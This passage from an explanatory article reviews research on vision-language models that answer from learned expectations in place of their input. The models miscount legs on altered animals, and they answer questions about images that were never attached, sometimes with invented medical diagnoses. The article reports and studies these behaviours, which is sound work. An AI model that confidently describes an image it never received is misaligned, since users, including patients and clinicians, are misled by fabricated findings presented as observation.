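StableDiffusionReconstruction did no better than chance, which is consistent with the convincing pictures it produced from shuffled scans. Brain-Diffuser scored 80 per cent, so its pictures depended at least partly on brain activity. It scored higher than iCNN, the critics' preferred method, and reached 72 per cent even on simple shapes that people had seen. These results don't contradict the critique, because judges can often choose correctly from category or rough layout alone.

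A high score on seen pictures did not reliably predict a high score on imagined ones. MindEye2 had the highest score on complex scenes that people had seen, 91 per cent, but scored 50 per cent on imagined simple shapes. The comparison is small, with 12 pictures in the seen condition and decoders trained on four people.

In every study in the review that scored reconstructions of imagined pictures against an original, participants had memorised the original beforehand. A decoder could therefore do fairly well by recognising the category and having the generator draw a typical example. Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which people imagine new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square. Researchers could then draw the correct picture without showing it to the participant.

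## Vision-language models that count four legs on a five-legged dog

A brain decoder can recognise a giraffe, and its generator then draws a typical one. Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer, can fail in a similar way. They usually combine an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model, which processes those numbers along with the question.

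When asked how many legs a dog in a picture has, a model can count them, or it can recognise a dog and answer four. Both methods give the right answer for nearly every photograph of a dog, so an ordinary benchmark can't distinguish them, but a picture of a five-legged dog can. The template here is a fact about dogs rather than an image of one, and the language model could have learned it from text alone.

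### Familiar things with one feature changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw 91 animals from the side and then add a leg to each, which gave 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked the pictures by hand and used each one at three sizes, for 273 images.

They made similar changes to other familiar things, adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, adding or removing a star or stripe on flags, and removing or replacing one piece on a chessboard set up for the start of a game. They also drew new grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours.

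They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. The table gives their average results on the altered pictures. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| What changed | Images | Correct answers | Answers equal to the usual count | Share of errors equal to the usual count |
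|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals: one extra leg | 273 | 2% | 94% | 96% |
| Car and shoe logos: an altered element | 207 | 6% | 93% | 99% |
| Flags: one star or stripe more or less | 120 | 9% | 89% | 98% |
| Chess and xiangqi: one piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26% | 68% | 92% |
| Game boards: one row or column more or less | 84 | 2% | 93% | 96% |
| Patterned grids: one odd cell | 168 | 22% | 43% | 56% |

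The paper's headline accuracy of 17 per cent is an average that includes optical illusions with yes/no questions, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Without the illusions, the average is 11 per cent. On the illusions, the models were right 78 per cent of the time for the classic versions and 24 per cent for versions altered to reverse the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the altered versions (66 per cent) than on the classic ones (43 per cent).

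### Why the wrong answers matter

Low accuracy alone could mean that the models are bad at counting. The pattern of errors makes that unlikely as the main explanation.

Suppose a model counts legs but is right only 70 per cent of the time, and its errors are equally likely to be one too high or one too low. It would answer four for 15 per cent of five-legged dogs and six for another 15 per cent, so half its errors would match the usual count. It would also get 30 per cent of ordinary dogs wrong. A model that recalls the usual number instead would get every ordinary dog right and would answer four whenever it got a five-legged dog wrong. The five models' results were very close to the pattern expected from recall.

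The comparison needs both ordinary and altered animals, because a model that always missed one leg would also answer four for a five-legged dog. But that model would answer three for an ordinary dog, and the tested models didn't.

Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids for the test, so the models can't have stored the right number for any cell. When a model's answer matched the surrounding cells, its expectation came from the rest of the picture. The model missed a detail in the image, but that isn't evidence of a template in its weights.

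### Prompts, captions and backgrounds

Asking the models to be careful hardly helped. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy from 17.1 to 18.9 per cent, and asking them to double-check the answer raised it to 19.8. For the animals, Vo and colleagues also told the models to locate each leg before counting, which raised accuracy from 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

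Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy to 12.6 per cent. The name doesn't indicate how many stripes are in the picture, so it can only have strengthened the association with the usual answer or interfered with how the models processed the image.

Removing the background had by far the largest effect. It raised accuracy to 38.1 per cent and cut the share of answers equal to the usual count from 76 to 35 per cent, so the models relied on the surroundings to trigger the stored answer. The edit may have removed more than the background, though. A related test on animals cropped the picture to its lower half, which removed the head and much of the body as well as the scenery.

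Besides recalling the usual count, the models also seem to have counted poorly once they had less to recognise. In the same figures, answers that were neither correct nor the usual count rose from 7 to 27 per cent, so about half of the answers that stopped matching the usual count became other mistakes.

### Matched pairs in CounterCount

Vo and colleagues used far fewer unaltered pictures than altered ones, and some of their subjects, such as the 19 lines of a Go board, are tedious even for people to count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of pictures with mostly small counts. For example, an image generator draws a rabbit with two ears, then edits the picture to give it four, leaving the rest unchanged. People checked all 554 pairs, which cover 379 subjects from birds to currency symbols.

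The main test offers four answers, which always include the true count and the usual one. Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on altered ones. On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1 per cent of the time and the other two wrong options 11.4 per cent of the time combined. The usual count therefore made up 77 per cent of errors, compared with the 33 per cent expected if the models had picked wrong options at random. If miscounts were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would explain about 6 of the 39 percentage points for the usual count, and recall of the usual count would explain the other 33.

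Models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. When an edit removed a part, such as one of four legs, 64 to 67 per cent of answers gave the usual count, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when an edit added a part. A model that recalls the usual count includes the missing leg in its answer, much as the phone camera filled in missing craters.

The researchers also used the pairs to test what triggers the stored answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. A name may matter only when a model hasn't already fully recognised the subject, which would reconcile this result with the harm that captions did in the earlier study. In a test with two models, Vo and colleagues found that naming the subject in the question cut accuracy on chess pieces from 27 to 9 per cent but didn't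 change accuracy on animals, which was already almost zero.

Alzahrani and colleagues avoid yes/no questions because vision-language models tend to answer yes. That tendency weakens one of Vo and colleagues' supporting results. The models Vo and colleagues tested scored 100 per cent on ordinary pictures and 25 per cent on altered ones when asked, for instance, whether an animal had four legs. A model that always answered yes would score 100 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 0 per cent on the altered ones, even if it had stored nothing about animals.

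### Where the evidence gets lost

The wrong counts have three main explanations. The image encoder might lose the extra leg, the language model might override it with the usual number, or the vision-language model as a whole might be unable to count.

Vo and colleagues tested the encoder of one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output to separate four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time. The full model, using the same encoder, was right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, and answered four for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals. So on animals, the full model was close to the middle grade of ignoring the input, where only coarse shape affects the answer.

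This result suggests that the encoder preserves information about the fifth leg, but the classifier may have detected traces of editing instead, because the five-legged pictures went through an extra editing step. A second version of the test used four or five plain rectangles, which have no such traces and no usual number. The classifier scored 99 per cent and the full model 66 per cent. The encoder therefore preserves the number of rectangles, but the full model is poor at reading it even when it has no stored answer to rely on.

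Alzahrani and colleagues looked for the loss inside the language model. They measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each tile of the picture when it produces its answer. In one model, the tiles with the altered part received 35 per cent more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones, and in another 20 per cent more. They then increased this attention directly. Attention weights are proportional to e^z, where z is a score for each tile, so adding log α to a tile's score multiplies its weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the relevant tiles have 5 per cent of the attention and α is 3, their new share is

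3 × 5/(3 × 5 + 95) = 13.6 per cent

This raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 percentage points across 14 open models. In some settings, the researchers also hid all the other tiles. The intervention adds nothing to the picture, so any improvement comes from information that the encoder had already passed on. The gain is small, and it is probably overstated because the researchers used hand-drawn boxes to mark where to look and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Attending to the right place also isn't sufficient. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered four.

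Stronger evidence for overriding comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They put worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. Where possible, half of the examples used altered pictures. The examples contain no information about the new picture and don't change the model's weights, so a model that can't see or count legs should gain little from them.

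Given 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27 points on altered pictures and 3 points on ordinary ones, averaged over five tasks that included counting, colours and shapes. On leg counting alone, it gained 29 points on altered animals and lost 6 on ordinary ones. Models with 4 or 8 billion weights gained much less, and Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help only when a model already has the underlying ability.

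Vo and colleagues had less success with two examples, one ordinary and one altered. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10 to 25 per cent, and to 61 per cent when the prompt also warned that the animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same warning, o4-mini gave the usual count in 13 per cent of its answers, down from 97 per cent, but only 8 per cent were correct. Nearly four fifths were some other wrong number.

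Some much smaller models can count the legs correctly. Moondream-2B, with 2 billion weights, marks the position of each leg, and counting those marks gave the right answer for 74 per cent of the altered animals. Molmo-72B reached 90 per cent on the animals for which it marked points. The legs in the altered pictures are therefore countable, and training a model to locate things helps more than making it larger. But Moondream got none of the patterned grids right, so the benefit didn't extend to every task.

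For animals and other things with a few large parts, overriding explains most of the errors, though poor counting contributes, especially at higher numbers. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent when the true count was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more. Loss in the encoder is harder to rule out for small features. The models Vo and colleagues tested scored 18 per cent on shoe logos but only 0.4 per cent on car badges, which take up much less of the picture. Low resolution isn't the main difficulty, however, because tripling the width of the images raised overall accuracy by less than 3 points.

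### Are the pictures fair?

The fifth leg in an edited picture might be half hidden or look like a mistake by the image generator. A sensible person who took it for a mistake might answer that the dog has four legs.

Several results limit this objection. Vo and colleagues drew the flags and boards with computer code, so those pictures have no botched edits, yet the models did badly on them too. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy rose from 49.5 to 53.8 per cent, so few of the errors came from misunderstanding what to count. Wang and colleagues used the same image generator to make or remake their ordinary pictures, so that the two sets would differ less in style.

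People can read the pictures without difficulty if they have time. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people, each of whom saw every picture for the same fixed time:

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Answers equal to the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

At a glance, people also tend to see a dog and answer four. But they need only two seconds to correct themselves, whereas the models failed even with much longer to process the picture.

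Still, the human scores are probably a little higher than people would get by glancing casually at a holiday photograph of a dog. Half the animals in that test were altered, so participants had reason to expect alterations after the first few. *CounterCount* reports 97.5 per cent for people on altered pictures, but that is the accuracy of the majority answer among 25 people per picture, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered.

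There is also a more basic defence of the models. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model's visual count is wrong 1 per cent of the time, always by mistaking four legs for five or five for four. If it counts five, the probability that the dog really has five legs is

(0.0001 × 0.99)/(0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. Answering four is then the best policy for ordinary photographs. If half the pictures are altered, the same calculation gives 99 per cent, and the model should trust its count. This would explain why examples with many altered animals help, and why they cost Wang and colleagues' model some accuracy on ordinary ones.

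The calculation also links two of the explanations, because the less reliably a model counts, the more it should rely on the usual number. But a model that weighed the evidence this way should respond strongly to a warning that pictures have been altered, and most of the models in *CounterCount* barely did. Even if the defence holds, such a model is little use for finding the one manufactured part in 10,000 with an extra hole.

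### Newer models and image tools

Newer models do better, but the improvement is uneven. The tests below use different pictures and question formats, and a random guess in *CounterCount* is right a quarter of the time, so scores can be compared only within a test.

| Model | Test | Date of results | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Vo and colleagues | 2025 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | Vo and colleagues | 2025 | 31% |
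| Claude Sonnet 5 | *CounterCount* | autumn 2026 | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | *CounterCount* | autumn 2026 | 62% |
| Gemma-4-31B | *CounterCount* | autumn 2026 | 65% |

GPT-5's improvement in 2025 came largely from counting chess pieces, where it scored 85 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on animals' legs. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score of all 16 models on *CounterCount*'s ordinary pictures, at 97 per cent, but scored below average on the altered ones.

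These *CounterCount* scores were measured with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the models can do in normal use. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. The effect of model size is less clear. Larger open models gave the usual count more often in Vo and colleagues' 2025 tests but generally less often in *CounterCount*, except in the Gemma-3 family.

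Tools for cropping and enlarging a picture, which remove the surroundings and bring out the detail, helped o4-mini only slightly. In a 2025 test on Vo and colleagues' largest images, they raised its accuracy from 23.2 to 25.1 per cent. The model used them for only 30 per cent of the questions. When it did, it was right 52 per cent of the time on average, but only 8 per cent on animals. Because the model chose when to use the tools, the 52 per cent figure may partly reflect easier questions.

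*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) tested image tools, including cropping and enlargement, on altered pictures from five domains, including counting and fashion. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 78 per cent on the originals and 47 per cent on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71 and 47 per cent. Cropping raised GPT-5's score on the altered pictures by 4.5 points, and an enlarged view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. With these tools, both models still got about two fifths or more of the altered pictures wrong.

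Tools can also make counting worse. *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026) measured how often models counted exactly right in general counting tasks. On one set of pictures, a full set of tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 96 to 100 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 58 per cent and GPT-5 mini's from 48 to 28 per cent. On a harder set of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51 per cent without tools and 49 per cent with them.

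## Vision-language models that answer with no image at all

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs still needs the picture to recognise a dog. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models usually answered anyway, and they were right often enough to keep most of their normal benchmark scores. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a model used its images. Whether models ignore the images they do receive is a separate question, and later tests show that leading models use them when a question requires it.

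### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, across 20 categories and sent them to models without any images. They call a response a mirage if it neither mentions the missing image nor expresses uncertainty. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100 per cent for most models.

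The invented details were specific and often contradictory. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

To look for a bias towards disease, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The researchers had told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged it to find something wrong. When they asked GPT-5 only to interpret a missing chest X-ray, it reported no acute abnormality.

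Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that a model given no image invents the most likely one for the question. People kept many of the training images because they showed something notable, so the invented image tends to show something notable too.

Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat apps than through their developer interfaces, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rate in the apps to a similar level. A failed upload could have the same effect if the software still reports an attachment.

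### What a score without images measures

The score that a model reaches when the image is withheld is called a no-input baseline. Asadi and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six benchmarks:

- MMMU-Pro, with questions from 30 academic subjects
- Video-MMMU and Video-MME, with questions about videos
- VQA-RAD, with questions about radiology images
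- MicroVQA, with questions about microscope images
- MedXpertQA-MM, with expert-level medical questions

Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99 per cent depending on the benchmark, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with images and 60 without. It keeps 60/80, or 75 per cent, of its accuracy. The images added 20 points, so the test has demonstrated at most 20 points of image use. Even that could be too high, because without images the model may have refused to answer some questions it could have guessed. But the two scores also can't rule out that the model read all 80 answers from the images, including the 60 it could have worked out from the text.

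The share of accuracy kept also depends on how easy it is to guess. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with the formula

ρ = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

where c is the score expected from random guessing. In the example, ρ is (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 33 per cent, if the questions have yes/no answers. With five options, it is (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 67 per cent. Two real benchmarks, BLINK and part of MathVerse, looked equally weak before the correction, with 83 and 85 per cent of accuracy kept. After it, the figures were 27 and 66 per cent.

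Asadi and colleagues did not correct for guessing, and the version of VQA-RAD they used has only yes/no questions. If a model scored 75 per cent on it with images, random guessing would still score about 50 per cent, or two thirds of that accuracy.

The paper's own counts of correct answers on three of the benchmarks also give lower figures for the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro. Without images, it kept 47 per cent of its accuracy on MicroVQA, 49 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM and 55 per cent on MMMU-Pro, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 63 and 75 per cent. By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 per cent on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them, which contradicts the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. Separate runs or different prompts might explain the discrepancy.

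### The text-only model that came top in radiology

Asadi and colleagues tested how much the wording of questions can reveal by training a language model that can't take images. It had 3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark for chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading image models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

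The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It learned patterns in the questions instead. For example, if the longest option is correct in 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions, a model could learn this from 100,000 examples and then score 60 per cent on new questions by always choosing it.

The test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions, so such shortcuts raise the score. A radiologist has no reason to know a benchmark's patterns, and knowing them wouldn't help with a patient. The result shows that a model can answer ReXVQA's questions without seeing an X-ray, but not that the leading image models did so. Ahmed and colleagues tested five general models on ReXVQA without special training. The models averaged 61 per cent accuracy without the X-rays and 74 per cent with them.

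### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often screen out questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess the answers. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silently removing the image. In one run, they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a reason. In the other, they sent the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. On all three benchmarks they tried, accuracy was lower when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two.

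Screening by guessing can therefore miss questions that a model can answer from the text, at least with GPT-5.1. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different ways, and that behaving as if an image were present lets it use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference, and the instruction to guess could also have made the model more cautious or changed how it reasoned. Neither run included an image, so the drop can't show how the model treats an image when it has one.

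### Filtering a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter deletes every question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images.

Filtering with three models removed about three quarters of each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The table gives accuracy with images before and after filtering.

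| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but the new gaps between them are only about five and ten questions. Chance could easily produce gaps that small, so the new rankings are weak evidence that the old ones were wrong.

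Lucky guesses also inflate the number of deleted questions. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right with probability

1 − (3/4)³ = 58 per cent

so the filter would delete more than half of a benchmark even if its wording gave nothing away. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models. It flagged 61 per cent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 70 per cent expected from independent random guesses. Among open-ended questions without a yes/no answer, where lucky guesses are rare, it flagged only 17.5 per cent.

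The main drawback is that the remaining questions depend on which models did the filtering. Adding a fourth model that guesses independently would raise the share of deleted questions from 58 to 68 per cent. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of models that weren't part of the filter. The filter also keeps questions whose wording points to the wrong answer, or whose official answer is wrong. This may partly explain why scores on MicroVQA fell to about 20 per cent, the score expected from guessing among five options.

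*HumanVQA* (2026) avoids the dependence on other models by testing each model on the questions it missed without the image, between 317 and 498 of the 960 depending on the model. But the models are then tested on different sets of questions.

### Looking for mirages in a model's activations

A correct answer looks the same whether the model got it from the image or from the text. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

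They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image as "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as "not mirage-like" if the model said it was unsure or couldn't answer when it had no image. They also reworded each question four times, because a small change in wording sometimes changed the label. This gave them pairs of responses about the same image and nearly the same question, but with different labels.

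They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations. On pairs from VQA-RAD, probes on the main stream of activations were right 75 per cent of the time for Ovis and 72 per cent for Qwen, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 62 per cent for Ovis and 59 per cent for Qwen, so the activations contain some information about the label beyond the choice of words. The Qwen probes scored only 58 per cent on MMMU-Pro and 57 per cent on MedXpertQA.

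Another kind of probe used the difference between activations with and without the image, and reached 97 and 96 per cent on VQA-RAD. However, this probe had an easier task, because the labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages are two separate failures. In what they call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question's wording and doesn't use visual information. With a spurious image, the wording isn't enough to give the answer, so the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Rewriting the questions could prevent textual bias but might not prevent spurious images.

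Their evidence comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. They measured how much a question's text helps the model with the formula

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but about a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Another model classified 98 per cent of the mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD, and 58 per cent on MMMU-Pro, as responses to questions that a person would need the image to answer. The models must therefore have based their VQA-RAD answers on something other than the text, possibly a spurious image.

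But the benchmarks also differ in format and subject, which could explain why the probes did better on one of them. If there were two failures, training separate probes on questions that need the image and questions that don't should have improved accuracy, but it didn't. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the mirages stop.

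### Blank images and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the loss used in training. For these models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, Q the question, V the image, and H the average uncertainty that remains about A. If the wording makes one of two answers 95 per cent likely and the image settles the matter, ignoring the image costs 0.20 per question. If the wording leaves both answers equally likely, it costs 0.69. So the more the wording gives away, the less reason training provides to read the image, just as a network gains little from detail that hardly varies.

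Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline to answer in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues added them. They first trained the connector, which links the image encoder to the language model, to match questions with the right images. They then trained the language model on each question paired separately with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray, and a wrong one from another field. The model had to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others.

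The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new questions, averaged over four training runs. An unsupported answer is one that treats the image as if it showed what the question asks about.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer to a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported answer to a wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unsupported answer to a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
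| Refusal or non-answer with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong image of the same kind is the hardest control because it looks broadly like the right one. A model can detect a blank image from its brightness alone, and an image from another field by recognising what kind of picture it is. To reject another patient's X-ray, it has to compare the details of the image with the question. These cases are also harder for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank ones. A similarly strict control for brain decoders is to replace a scan with one for another picture in the same category.

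Another experiment shows why a test with blank images alone isn't enough. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model only on right images and blank images, it never gave an unsupported answer for a blank image, but did so for 92 per cent of wrong images of either kind. It had learned to refuse black images without learning to check whether an image fits the question.

The full method reduced unsupported answers on all ten models tested, from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. It also led to more refusals when the image was right. In the worst run, InternVL3-8B wrongly declined or failed to answer 44 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 53 to 36 per cent.

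Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran similar controls on later commercial models in *Detect Before You Leap*. When given blank or wrong images, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty 76 per cent of the time, Kimi K3 92 per cent and GPT-5.4 97 per cent. These rates may be too high, because answers that correctly described the wrong image also counted. When asked to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the models wrongly accepted only 15, 16 and 24 per cent of the blank or wrong images. They could therefore recognise most mismatches, but often didn't mention them unless the prompt asked for a check.

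Miah and colleagues also used CLIP to build a separate detector that compares the question with the image before the model's answer reaches the user. It distinguished right images from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.91 when the wrong images came from other fields, but only 0.74 when they were of the same kind. For chest X-rays in ReXVQA, a version without the check for blank images scored 0.50 on wrong images of the same kind, no better than guessing.

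### Is the benchmark at fault, or the model?

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus treats the findings of Asadi and colleagues as evidence that current models lack visual understanding. He expects many jobs that require visual understanding to be safe until entirely new techniques arrive.

But a high score without images primarily reflects a fault in the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images", and their filtered results support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.8 per cent of the filtered MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images, although it had missed every one of them without images. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent.

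The same models can also look blind on one benchmark and not on another. These are average results for the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested:

| Benchmark | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
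| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 57% | 60% | 3 |

A model that ignored its images could not score 77 points higher on documents with them than without them. The small gain on MicroVQA is harder to interpret. The wording of its questions may make the answers too easy to guess, or the models may be poor at reading microscope images. A limit on answer length may also have lowered some scores with images.

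Newer benchmarks vary just as widely. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 36 per cent of questions correctly with images and 21 per cent without, and only 9 per cent of responses to questions without images mentioned that the image was missing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image from the basic questions lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points.

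*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest result for a recent model. Its 522 questions cover things that people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 per cent with the pictures and videos and 6.6 per cent without them. The model was told not to guess in the run without them, which probably lowered that score. But even if guessing had raised it to 20 per cent, more than 30 points would still have depended on the pictures and videos. GPT-6 Astra therefore used what it was shown, but it still missed much of what people notice, since people scored 93.1 per cent.

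## How to test a suspected template detector

The eight cases show that the right test depends on how the network ignores its input. Withholding the image revealed that some vision-language models could answer from a question's wording alone. The same test would have missed the problem in the phone camera, which adds craters only when something like the moon is in view.

| Case | What the network read | What it supplied | Score that looked good | Test that exposed it | Did the testers have the weights? |
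|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone camera | A disc with the moon's dark patches | Craters and fine texture | Close match with a real photo of the moon | Blurred moon, grey squares | No |
| Deep network trained on one image | Almost nothing | The training image, a 7 | Perfect copy of the training image | Any other image | Yes |
| Casper's digit classifier | Overlap with a stored 1 | A yes/no label | 95.58% accuracy | Inspecting and disabling neurons | Yes |
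| Classifiers with a planted patch | The patch's position | A class label | Near-perfect accuracy on new images with the patch | Removing the patch | Yes |
| 3D reconstruction | Mainly the kind of object | A typical shape | Leading IoU scores | Comparison with a look-up method | Yes |
| Brain decoders | Mainly the category of picture | A realistic scene | Pairwise scores above 90% | Artificial shapes, removing a category from training | Yes |
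| Vision-language models counting parts | The kind of animal or object | The usual count | 100% on unaltered pictures | Adding a leg | Only for open models |
| Vision-language models without an image | The question's wording | An answer, often with invented details | High benchmark accuracy | Withholding the image | Mostly no |

Casper wanted his digit classifier to use a template, so its accuracy was not misleading. In the other rows, the networks scored well because the stored pattern or shortcut happened to give the right answer for the inputs used. Most of the tests needed only the network's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run them too.

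It makes sense to start with the easiest test, because it may show that the benchmark score was never worth explaining. As in medicine, a positive result is evidence of the fault.

### Withhold or shuffle the input

This test needs only a second run of the benchmark, with the images removed or shuffled so that each question or scan is paired with the wrong image. If the score hardly falls, the original score is not evidence that the network uses the images, though it may still use them.

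If the score drops sharply, the network must use something from the image, but perhaps only the outline. Shuffling within categories, as in the giraffe example for brain decoders, shows whether the network uses anything beyond the category. Blank images are a weaker control because a network can learn to recognize them.

### Compare the network with a look-up method

Anyone with the training data can build a retrieval baseline like the one in the 3D comparison and score it on the same test. If the baseline scores as well as the network, the benchmark can't show that the network uses the detail in its input, but that doesn't prove the network is retrieving training examples. Outputs that are consistently closer to a training example than to the correct answer would be stronger evidence of retrieval.

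If the network clearly outscores the look-up method, it does more than return whole training examples, though it may still assemble its output from stored parts. This result is weak evidence if the look-up method was poor, so testers should also score an oracle that picks the training example closest to the correct answer. If the oracle's score is nearly perfect, the test set contains near-duplicates of the training set and should be replaced.

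### Keep the coarse shape and change the detail

The blurred moon and the five-legged dog are controlled inputs of this kind. They take more work, because someone has to make and check the images. The altered input must still look enough like the original to trigger the template, which Input's clove of garlic did not. The change should also be one the network couldn't predict, such as an irregular mark in a random place.

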